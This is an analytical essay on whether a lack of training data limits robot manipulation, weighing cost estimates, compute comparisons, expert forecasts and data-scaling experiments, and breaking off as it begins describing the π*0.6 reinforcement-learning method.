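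How long the rest would take depends on the target and on whether collection speeds up. Yao Maoqing, who runs the Chinese data company 觅蜂科技, proposed a much lower target than Goldberg's. He told a forum in Shanghai that robots would need about 100 million hours of data to follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks without extra training (董, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, 2026). A still lower target is the amount of text used to train GPT-3, the 2020 language model. Potter puts it at 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,800 years to read at the speed used above. The table starts from Generalist's total in April 2026.

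| Target | Years of data | Time needed at 10,000 hours a week | Time needed if the total keeps growing 85% every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's text | 1,800 | 29 years | 2.3 years |
| Yao's 100 million hours | 11,400 | 190 years | 3.6 years |
| Goldberg's estimate | 100,000 | 1,700 years | 5 years |

The time needed to reach the target depends heavily on its size if collection stays at its 2025 rate, but if the total grows exponentially, even a target more than fifty times higher adds less than three years. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether collection will keep accelerating, which Generalist's two totals don't show. Going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months takes about 10,600 hours a week, hardly more than the company was already collecting in November, so steady collection fits the totals about as well as exponential growth does. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied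 Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, gives no new total.

The five-year path would also require around 600,000 people working full-time by its end, when Generalist would be recording about 25 million hours a week. But 1,700 years is surely too pessimistic, because it assumes that one company collects all the data and never expands. Dyna Robotics, for example, says it has more than 200,000 hours of its own.

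Goldberg's remedy could work faster than either path, but only with a large fleet. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years, which is as much as five or six machines would collect by running day and night. The Chinese robot maker 智元 (AgiBot) had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026, according to a Shanghai official at the same forum. If all of them worked and recorded for eight hours a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data in 20 years, but that would require 15,000 jobs that robots can already do.

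Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) calls the data shortage a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot needs data to become useful and has to be useful before many people will buy it. Dream Labs sells access to a model that it says can control two-armed robots that were not in the training data. If the model works well enough, a new robot could start earning money without a large dataset of its own.

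### Whether all these hours count

Goldberg's definition excludes all the hours of data used to train Generalist's base models, because they come from wearable devices and contain no robot commands. This definition seems too strict. Generalist says its GEN-1 model needed only about one hour of robot data for each task on which it reached 99% success. If wearable recordings reduce the robot data a task requires, they substitute for it, though perhaps not hour for hour.

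Ambi's 22 years of data do meet the definition, and they far exceed the one-year dataset that Goldberg used for comparison. But they show parcels, so they probably contain little about folding shirts. Generalist compared models pretrained on different datasets and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Hours are therefore a poor measure of the shortage, since a thousand hours of data from a thousand kitchens may be far more useful than another thousand hours from one sorting line.

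Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, argues that useful data are repetitive and boring rather than varied, because only continuous recording under the same rules shows how an operation changes over time. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* that Dexory sells the data its robots collect in warehouses. Danescu may still be right about warehouses, where a model has to learn one operation well, but his argument is less convincing for household robots.

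Generalist also has a stake in how people see the shortage. In November 2025 it announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". In the same announcement, it reported that performance improved with more pretraining data on every task it measured, which suggests that even a company with more data than any other could still benefit from more.

### Whether robots need as much data as language models

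In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Goldberg says he thinks robots may need more data than language models because of the number of ways things can move. A sentence is a string of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000. An object has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand has about 20. The number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom. With ten settings for each degree of freedom, an object has a million configurations and a hand has 10²⁰.

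But the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how much data a model needs. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁸⁶ strings of 20 words, and language models learned to write from a tiny fraction of them because real text is full of patterns. Useful hand movements are full of patterns too, but nobody knows how many examples a model needs to learn them. Goldberg himself sees a little hope in how well neural networks compress images, which also have a huge number of possible configurations.

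Time may also be the wrong basis for comparison. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens, while Generalist's latest model issues 100 movement commands a second, or 360,000 an hour. At that rate, 500,000 hours would hold 180 billion commands, more than half the number of tokens in GPT-3's training data. This count overstates the amount of information, since a hand barely moves in a hundredth of a second. Yao puts the gap between robot data and the data of leading language models at more than 10,000-fold whether he counts tokens or hours, but there are many ways to count a robot's tokens.

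How much data robots need also depends on the learning method. A ten-year-old can clear a table after less than seven years of waking experience. Evolution supplied part of that ability, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows that the 100,000-year figure is not a fixed requirement. Language models need far more text than a child hears, and a better learning method might reduce the amount of data robots need.

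Robots can also benefit from the data already used to train language models. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the general model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was strikingly good. This makes it harder to argue that robots need as much recorded data of their own as language models have, though it does not show that text and images are enough if AI companies have been training their models for robots, as Playground suspects.

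### What an hour of data costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay for data, but the price of the equipment gives a rough idea. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay on the state of robot learning, puts a mobile kit with four arms at a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. Dream Labs says a capable pair of arms now costs as little as $2,000. The estimates below assume that the equipment lasts 2,000 hours of recording and that labour costs $20 an hour. Wages vary a lot between countries, so the differences between methods are more informative than the totals.

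| Method | Main costs | Rough cost per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation with a $30,000 robot | operator, robot | $35 |
| Teleoperation with $2,000 arms | operator, robot | $21 |
| Wearable capture | wearer, device | a little over $20, or much less if the wearer is already being paid for the work |
| Robots at work | storage, repairs, people who step in | low if the work pays for the robot |
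| Simulation | engineers who build the scenes, computing | falls as the same scenes run for longer |
| Internet video | processing and labelling | no recording cost |

As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training, partly because the controls are clumsy and operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. If half is usable, the cost per useful hour doubles to about $70 with the expensive robot and $42 with the cheap arms. Better touch feedback would then produce more useful data for the same money, so part of the data shortage comes from limits in hardware.

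Cheap robot arms remove most of the cost advantage of wearable capture, which needs no robot. But people still complete more actions per hour with their own hands than by controlling a robot, and wearables can also record in places where nobody would install one.

Money alone does not make it impossible to collect 100,000 years of data. That much data would cost about $17.5 billion at $20 an hour, or about $61 billion at $70 an hour. Yao's 100 million hours would cost $2 billion at the lower rate. For comparison, venture capital firms put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot companies in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. About 440,000 people could record 100,000 years of data in one year of full-time work. It would be a huge project, and a wasteful one if the recordings were repetitive or only fitted robots that soon became obsolete.

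### What the computing gap shows

Epoch AI considered a different possible limit, the computing power used for training. It estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models tested on real robots by their developers, and fitted a trend to the 14 that ranked among the five largest when they appeared. It also fitted a trend to the training compute of the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025 the manipulation trend was at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the general trend at about 2 × 10²⁶, so the largest manipulation models were using about 1% as much compute. The trends are uncertain, and the share could plausibly range from a few tenths of a per cent to several per cent.

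Even the 1% figure overstates how much compute developers used for robotics specifically, because Epoch AI counted all the compute behind any model that affects the robot's actions, including the earlier training of a language or image model. The largest training effort specific to robotics used about 10²³ operations, about one five-thousandth of what xAI used for its general model Grok 4.

Many of the best manipulation systems came from companies that also train much larger models. Those companies could have used more compute on robots, so Epoch AI concludes that something other than a lack of compute probably made doing so unattractive. With too little data, for instance, more compute mostly means training on the same recordings again. Epoch AI also warns that robots could improve quickly if the data shortage ended, because the compute already exists.

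The comparison does not show that data is the missing input. Epoch AI bases that part of its conclusion on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, so that part is not independent of the expert opinions it seems to confirm. Epoch AI also names hardware as a possible limit. Other possible explanations are that controllers have to respond quickly, which favours small models, and that companies may earn more by using their chips for chatbots.

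The 1% figure is also partly out of date. In 2022, PaLM-SayCan was a major outlier in Epoch AI's data because it used one of the largest language models of its day to choose a robot's actions. GPT-6 Astra and other general models now do something similar. Epoch AI counts all of a model's training compute when the model controls a robot, so the gap disappears for robots controlled by leading general models. The gap may well persist in models trained mainly on physical data.

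Generalist's training speed suggests that such models can still run short of data. The company says its systems can process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, enough to get through the first 270,000 hours in less than five days. GEN-1.5 trained for more than eight months, long enough at that speed to go through 57 years of recordings nearly 30 times. Generalist hasn't said that it trained GEN-1.5 at that speed, and it kept adding data, but computing power does not seem to have been scarcer than data.

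### Will data solve robotics?

Goldberg also moderated a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation, which closed a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the debate published alongside his editorial. The organisers assigned three roboticists to each side, and *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025) explains that the speakers first defended their assigned positions and later moved towards their own. Their opening speeches are therefore a good guide to each side's arguments but weak evidence of what the speakers believe.

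Daniela Rus of MIT, arguing for data, said that physics gives clean models of controlled environments but that its assumptions fail outside them. Nobody can write equations for folding whatever laundry comes out of a dryer. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports an example from her colleague Russ Tedrake, whose team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Rus and Tedrake also argued that practical knowledge often comes before theory, as when people built working ships and engines long before they understood the physics.

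Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech added that data could unite robotics, where researchers have developed separate methods for different problems. A model trained on everyone's data would give them a common foundation. He thought the field needed a lot of empirical work before it could return to elegant theory.

On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that more data is not necessarily new data. She said that robots, like students, need good examples rather than more of them. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, so a robot with more built-in knowledge can learn from fewer examples. She warned that without models, engineers risk building systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the cost of collecting demonstrations by hand and training on them. He also pointed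 out that a system that handles more than 99% of cases can still cause a catastrophe in the rest, as with self-driving cars.

The two sides were closer than the title suggests. Nobody argued that robots could do without data, and Tedrake said afterwards that the field would probably need both data and models. The question was also about the long run, so data could be insufficient to "solve" robotics and still be what most limits progress today. Billard's argument is the most relevant to the present shortage. If she is right, another hour of ordinary recordings adds little, and the field instead lacks a way to find informative examples. Kaelbling's argument implies that better software can replace data, which would make a shortage of recordings less serious than Goldberg's arithmetic suggests.

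The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that data will eventually solve robotics, but it gives hardware a large role in the field's history. It credits the recent boom mainly to two projects, ALOHA and UMI, which let people record demonstrations cheaply with robot arms and hand-held grippers. Before these projects, laboratories had little data because robots were expensive and awkward to use. The essay also predicts that people will reach the limits of what they can record by hand, after which robots will have to learn more from their own attempts.

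### What researchers think now, and their forecasts

Researchers have not agreed on one explanation since the debate. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published in January 2026, Goldberg still described a massive shortage of data, particularly for manipulation. Oana Jinga, another founder of Dexory, told Lichtenberg in November that robots lag far behind chatbots because the industry lacks the data to train them.

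Several speakers at the Shanghai forum in July 2026 emphasized the kind of data more than the amount. Xu Danfei of Georgia Tech said that teleoperation misses delicate actions such as kneading dough or picking up a thin sheet. His team has about 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, but he stressed that it cannot simply replace robot data because people and robots have different joints and make contact differently. Ma Yecheng of Dyna Robotics thinks the most valuable data are recordings of working robots making mistakes and recovering from them, because customers have little use for a robot that often fails.

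Others named software as the limit. Zhang Zhengyou, who heads Tencent's robotics laboratory, said that robotics still has no equivalent of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and doubted that a single small model could solve everything. Ren Zhiyi of Physical Intelligence argued that a model should also receive information about each recording, such as a quality score or a note that the robot made an error. This would let developers get more out of their existing data. Wang Zunxuan of Genesis AI described the whole problem as systems engineering, from the gloves that record touch to the software that tests the finished model, and refused to single out one input.

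The forum ended with forecasts of when robots would have their "ChatGPT moment". Yao said two years, Zhao Zihao of Sunday Robotics said three at most, and Ma said four. Zhang expected three to five years, Ren four to five, and Xu five. These forecasts are weak evidence of what the field expects, because only six people gave them, Yao's two companies organised the event, and five of the six work for companies that develop robots or the models that control them. Yao, who sells data, gave the shortest forecast and made it depend mainly on data. Ren said that before he joined Physical Intelligence, he would have answered ten years. He may have learned something there that outsiders don't know, or he may have become more optimistic because his colleagues are.

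Goldberg is much more sceptical. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoids would not become surgeons or household butlers within two, five or even ten years. But he and Yao were forecasting different things. Yao defined the "ChatGPT moment" as the point when robots can follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks without extra training, and he expected success rates of 70 to 80% at that point. A robot that fails at a quarter of its tasks could meet his definition in 2028 and still be years away from working as a butler or surgeon.

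## Experiments that add training data

Forecasts show what people in the field expect, but experiments can test more directly whether a lack of data limits robots. Researchers train the same model on increasing amounts of data and measure how much it improves. If the model keeps improving, more data would help it, but if it stops, something else is limiting it.

Researchers measure improvement by prediction error and by success on real robots. To measure prediction error, they set some recordings aside, show the model what the cameras saw at each moment, and compare the movement it predicts with the one the demonstrator made. This takes little effort because no robot has to move. Success on real robots is slower and noisier to measure, but it is closer to what people want to know.

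### Reading a scaling law

When researchers plot prediction error against the amount of data, the points often lie close to a curve of the form

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. D_c sets the scale, and α determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, which removes about 19% of the error if α is 0.3. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is about ten times as much if α is 0.3 and about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1.

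More data can't bring a robot model's error all the way to zero, because two people reach for the same cup in slightly different ways and no model can predict both exactly. This formula has no such limit, so some scaling laws add a constant for the error that always remains. Without the constant, predictions far beyond the measured range tend to be too optimistic.

A model with ten times the data usually also trains for longer, so some of its improvement may come from the extra computing. Giving every model the same amount of training comes closest to changing only the data, but a model with little data then trains on the same recordings many times and may start to memorize them.

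### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist ran one of the largest experiments of this kind for GEN-0, the model it announced in November 2025. It first varied the model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. On a long task absent from the training data, the prediction error of a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped falling, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving.

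Model size limited how much Generalist's models could gain from more data. More recordings would have done little for the 1-billion-parameter model, but they still helped the larger ones. Generalist's claim that robotics is "no longer limited by data" was therefore true only of its small models.

Generalist then took versions of the model pretrained on different amounts of data and post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks at once, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16. The pretraining and post-training recordings came from different people in different places, so the improvement could not have come from the same rooms appearing in both.

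The trend also held on real robots, in comparisons where evaluators did not know which model they were watching. With only 5.6 hours of post-training data, models with more pretraining data succeeded more often. But the highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, came from models trained on both the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of post-training data. Even the full pretraining dataset did not make up for having only a hundredth as many recordings of the tasks themselves.

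GEN-1, from April 2026, seemed to remove that limitation. Generalist reports these success rates, with about one hour of robot data per task.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because both results come from versions of GEN-0. But one version had all of the pretraining data and the other had none, so the results can't show how much a little more data would help.

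The increase from 64% to 99% doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Generalist also used more computing power and changed its methods of pretraining, post-training and running the model. GEN-1 also learned from the results of its own attempts. A rough calculation suggests that data had a small direct effect. The failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the dataset grew by about 85%. If data alone caused that drop and failures followed a power law, the exponent would have to be nearly 6, but the steepest exponent for failures in any study below is 0.72.

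The three tasks are also a favourable sample. Generalist says that some of the other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 can reach.

### Adding hours and testing on real robots

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained LingBot-VLA on teleoperated recordings from nine types of two-armed robot. As they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, success on 25 test tasks rose throughout, with no sign of levelling off. The trend was broadly the same for the three types of robot tested.

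Success rates can still be rising with more data yet remain far too low for a useful robot. On the full set of 100 tasks and four types of robot, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in 17% of trials, even after Wu and colleagues had post-trained it on 130 demonstrations of every task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 13%. Results varied widely between tasks. On one robot, LingBot-VLA completed at least one task in all 15 trials but never completed dozens of others.

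*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the robotics team of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. The scaling experiments used only about 20,000 hours because the team lacked the computing power to repeat the training on the full dataset. The team pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of this smaller dataset, post-trained each version in the same way, and tested each on four household tasks. The post-training data included these tasks, but in other places and with other objects.

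| Pretraining on hand-held recordings | Success in unfamiliar places |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of recordings added 27 percentage points, more than the next 17,500 hours combined. The gains were largest on tasks with difficult contact. The robot never put away the shoes without the recordings, but it succeeded 75% of the time with all 20,000 hours.

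The team stopped training early on the two smallest subsets because the models had begun to memorize the recordings. Their training therefore used less computing power, but training them longer on the same recordings would probably have made them worse.

Xiaomi's team also varied the size of the model, which allows a rare direct comparison between adding data and enlarging the model. Success rose from 61% to 75% when the model grew from about 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters, and to 79% at 10.5 billion. For the 5.1-billion-parameter model, the last doubling of data had added six points, while doubling the model's size added four. With only four tasks, that difference is too small to show which input limited the model more. The team calls data the main bottleneck, but bases this on prediction error, which varied more with the amount of data than with model size.

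The cleanest of these experiments is in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). It tests E2EWAM, a world-action model, which predicts future camera images as well as the robot's next movements. The team trained a separate version on each of five datasets, of 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours. Each dataset contained all the smaller ones and had the same mix of tasks. Every version got the same amount of training, enough to go through the largest dataset about once and the smallest about 15 times.

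Zhao and colleagues then post-trained each model on five real tasks, including folding clothes, plugging in a USB connector and making iced tea. They tested the models with objects, backgrounds and speeds that were absent from the post-training data. The success rate rose from 8% to 37% as pretraining data grew from 200 to 3,000 hours. Because computing power was the same for every model, the difference must come from training on new recordings instead of repeating the same ones.

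Each doubling of the data added about 7.5 percentage points in this experiment, and an average of about 7 between Xiaomi's smallest and largest datasets. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks and robots were different. If the gain per doubling is constant, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many new hours of data as the last.

In the same study, a change in method also improved results without new data. In a smaller experiment with 245 hours of recordings, Zhao and colleagues compared a model that learned only to predict movements with one that also learned to predict the next few camera images. On a simulated benchmark with changed conditions, the first model succeeded 2% of the time and the second 27%. This was a small model on a different test, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the one from 15 times as much data. Still, it suggests that a model can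 need more data partly because it learns too little from the data it has.

### Adding computing power to a fixed dataset

Another way to look for a data shortage is to keep the data fixed and increase everything else. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) did this with a world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot moves in a certain way. To control a robot, the system tries out many sequences of movements in the world model and carries out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the desired result. It then plans again.

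The team trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets, which together contain about 6,700 hours of robot activity. They fitted several formulas to the results of the smaller models and checked which best predicted the errors of the two largest. The best was

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the computing power used for training and E is the error that would remain however much computing power the team added. The term with γ lets the exponent change as C grows. On recordings from a real robot, this formula's predictions for the largest models were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law with a constant E.

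The fitted E was about 0.2, and the largest models were already close to it. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more recordings and more variety in them, because adding parameters alone won't be enough. This is more direct evidence of a data shortage than Epoch AI's comparison of training compute, because the researchers increased computing power and saw the benefit run out.

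But the limit also depended on how the models were trained. In the last phase of training, the team had some models predict ten steps ahead instead of two, partly with sharper images. This lowered the fitted E without any new recordings. The "irreducible" error in a scaling law is therefore fixed only for a given training method.

### Whether prediction error predicts success

If prediction error reliably predicted success, laboratories could replace most robot tests with a calculation. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, both measures improved steadily as the amount of data increased. Generalist also found that the two measures moved in the same direction.

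The relationship does not always hold. Zholus and colleagues tested their world models in a simulated kitchen where the arm had to reach around an obstacle. Among models trained to predict two steps ahead, smaller ones often did better than larger ones, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the models were trained to predict ten steps ahead, the larger ones once again did better. Prediction error had been a poor guide because the models learned to predict the near future, while the task required planning further ahead.

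Success can also stay at zero as training increases, even while error falls smoothly. In another simulated task, the robot had to push an object towards a target. None of the models succeeded until training reached about 10²² operations, after which they all began to succeed. A laboratory that tested only models trained with less than this would have concluded that scaling didn't help.

Prediction error is an average over every moment of a recording, but a task can fail in a single moment. A gripper that is three millimetres off does no harm while carrying a peg through the air, but the same error at the edge of a hole ruins the attempt and hardly changes the average. Xiaomi's comparison of model sizes may be an example, since the larger models had only slightly lower prediction error but succeeded much more often.

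A model can also have a high prediction error for a harmless reason. If half of all demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that always passes on the left will make large errors on half the recordings but never hit the obstacle. Generalist therefore also measures reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes movements that are unlikely in the recordings. When Generalist combined two of its datasets, the resulting model had a higher prediction error than models trained on either one, but a lower divergence. According to the company, models with low error and low divergence tend to learn best from further demonstrations, while models with high error and low divergence can be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

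Prediction error is useful for comparing versions of one model trained on different amounts of the same kind of data. It is much weaker evidence when the method, the model's size or the type of data also changes. In the largest scaling study so far, as Zholus and colleagues describe it, Dyna Robotics trained a model on a million hours of video of people and robots and measured how well it predicted actions. Such a result can show that the model still had something to learn, but not how much better it would perform tasks such as folding shirts.

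### More hours or more varied hours

The experiments above cannot fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data, because a dataset with eight times the hours usually also contains more rooms, objects and people.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of more demonstrations. According to *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), success in new places and with new objects followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Adding demonstrations in the same setting helped far less.

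Generalist reached a similar conclusion by comparing eight datasets from different suppliers. Some recorded specific tasks, and others showed people doing whatever they liked. The published results support the conclusion only weakly. Prediction error differed by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets. If error fell as a power of dataset size with an exponent of 0.3, a laboratory could get the same improvement from about 16% more data. Generalist also doesn't give the size of each dataset, so outsiders can't check how much of the difference came from volume.

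An hour of training data may also help much less if it comes from a different robot. Wu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 did about as well as π0.5 on the Galaxea R1 Pro robot, where both succeeded in about 14% of trials, but far worse on the other three robots. They attribute GR00T's relative success on the R1 Pro to the large amount of data from that robot in its pretraining.

The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba tried to get around this problem by making data from different robots more alike. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes a dataset of about 38,100 hours, built entirely from public robot recordings and video of people. Its composition shows that a total number of hours can be misleading.

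| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Robot recordings, including simulation | 11,420 |
| Video of people using their hands | 1,933 |
| The same video of people, altered to show 15 types of robot | 24,808 |

Almost two thirds of the dataset consists of altered copies of videos of people. Software tracks the person's hand and works out where a gripper would have to be to make the same movement. It then searches for a position from which a robot arm could reach every point, erases the hand from the video and draws in the arm. Because people move faster than teleoperated robots, the team also slowed the movements by a factor of 1.7 to 4.

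The copies add more kinds of robots, but no new objects, rooms or ways of doing a task. They also contain no force data, and the gripper only appears to touch objects. Counting each original recording once leaves about 13,400 hours.

The Qwen Team argues that adding data from different robots can do harm unless the recordings describe the same movement in the same way. One dataset might record a movement relative to the robot's base and another relative to its hand, so identical movements are recorded as different numbers. The team converted movements into directions as seen from the camera wherever it had the camera's position. It also filtered out faulty recordings. In one part of a public dataset, 81% of the recordings failed a test of whether the robot's movements followed its commands in the right order. Collecting more recordings with this fault would not have improved the dataset.

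The resulting model did well with fewer hours of training data than some of its competitors. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that the model succeeded in 35.9% of trials on RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, compared with 16.9% for π0.5. Xiaomi's own model, with more than 100,000 hours of pretraining, reached 57.4%. The models also differ in design, size and training, so these results don't establish a scaling law. They show that careful processing can make public data much more useful, but not how many hours of new recordings it replaces.

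### New places and new tasks

More pretraining data clearly helps robots do familiar tasks in unfamiliar places. Xiaomi found this for household tasks, and Zhao and colleagues found it for new objects and backgrounds. The evidence is weaker that more data helps robots do entirely new tasks, though that ability would make them much more useful.

Most developers test new tasks only after post-training on demonstrations of them. Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations the robot needs, as it did in Toyota's tests. Wu and colleagues report that LingBot-VLA did better on eight tasks with 80 demonstrations of each than π0.5 did with 130. Xiaomi's team tested four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer with paper. Using 36 hours of data for these tasks, a quarter of what the team had, its full model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. With ten trials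 per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. GEN-1 is a more extreme case. Generalist had pretrained it only on wearable recordings, so it had to adapt to the robot and the task at the same time.

Tasks without any demonstrations are much harder. RoboCasa365 includes long tasks that combine familiar steps in ways absent from the training data. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 32% of trials on these, compared with 57% on long tasks it had trained on. The previous best result on the new combinations was 15%, from Qwen-RobotManip. ABot-M0.6 succeeded in 48% of trials on the familiar long tasks but only 8% on the new ones. This suggests that some models mostly memorize whole tasks, while others can recombine what they have learned.

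Broad pretraining is therefore beginning to help with new combinations, at least in simulation. None of these experiments shows how success on tasks without demonstrations grows with hours of data, because the models differ in too many ways. That is probably the most important missing measurement in this field. If this kind of success also grew by about 7 points with each doubling of the data, a company could estimate how much data a general-purpose robot would need, which nobody can now do with any confidence.

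### Precision and reliability

More data may also bring too little improvement where a job demands great precision. Xu and colleagues studied this in simulation, with more than 100 training runs. In their main test, an arm had to push a square peg into a hole that was between 4 and 10 millimetres wider than the peg. For each hole width, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the width.

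| Clearance | Exponent | Demonstrations needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as many |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times as many |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times as many |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times as many |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times as many |

Xu and colleagues describe the relationship with the formula

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the clearance, and m, n and c are constants. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the number of demonstrations. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Tightening the clearance from 10 to 6 millimetres increases 1/(P − c) by 0.14, and tightening it from 4 to 2.5 increases it by about 6. Since this number is in turn multiplied by m and then appears in an exponent, collecting enough data soon becomes hopeless.

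But c depends on the robot's sensors as well as the task. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c to 3.85 millimetres. If the formula is right, a robot with that camera could learn to insert a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance, given enough demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations would be enough without the camera.

Better demonstrations helped as well. The team's original demonstration program realigned the peg twice before inserting it. It succeeded 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres, but its corrections made the task harder for the model to learn, because they paired similar camera images with different movements. A more direct program succeeded only about half the time, but when the team trained the model on just that program's successful attempts, c fell to 1.27 millimetres.

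Model size also mattered, as it had for GEN-0. In a task of rolling a ball to a target, a small network showed almost no regular improvement with more data, while a larger network's improvement followed the power law closely.

The study took place entirely in simulation, and each point on the curves comes from a single training run. The values of c are extrapolations, since the team never tested a clearance below 4 millimetres. The exact limits may well be wrong, but the exponents in the table come from the measured range and show the same pattern.

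Reliability has a similar problem, even in tasks that don't need much precision. In Xiaomi's experiment, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, an exponent of about 0.3. If that trend continued, a 90% success rate in unfamiliar places would take about 20 times as much data, or 400,000 hours, which is less than Generalist already has. A 99% success rate would take about 900 million hours, roughly Goldberg's 100,000 years. These figures are only a rough guide because they are extrapolated from four tasks, far beyond the measurements. But with any exponent near 0.3, each halving of the failure rate takes about ten times the data.

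GEN-1 reached 99% on its three tasks with far less data than that, because Generalist trained it on each task and let it learn from its own attempts. So a company that needs a robot to do one job reliably can record that job, choose cleaner demonstrations or add a camera, all of which are much cheaper than collecting more general recordings. A company that wants a robot to work reliably in any home can't do this for every task and room in advance. General data for that goal is still scarce, and at the rates measured so far, collecting more with the same methods would be a very slow way to reach it.

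## Experiments that change the control software

Collecting more data in the same way would improve robots slowly, so better control software may be quicker. To test this, researchers change the software and keep the robot and its training data the same. If the robot then does much better, the old software was limiting it. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because different software might still have worked.

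Experiments that change the control software usually change the data too. A robot that practises makes new recordings. A controller built on a video model benefits from the video used to train that model. Some methods can use recordings that would make another controller worse, which enlarges the useful dataset without new recordings. GEN-1 is an extreme example, since Generalist changed its data, computing power and methods at once.

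### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

Reinforcement learning lets a controller improve on its demonstrations through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a large vision-language-action model at the company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
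2. A second model, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many time steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very far from success.
3. The system labels each recorded movement as positive if it brought the robot closer to success than the value function expected, and as negative otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The controller trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, its developers set the label to positive, so the controller produces the kind of movement that went well.

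The label depends on a quantity called the advantage. If V is minus the expected number of steps until success, then the advantage of a movement that takes N steps is

A = V(after) − V(before) − N

Suppose the value function predicts that a task will take 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is −230 + 300 − 50 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the second prediction is 270 instead, the advantage is −20. The team sets the threshold for a positive label separately for each task.

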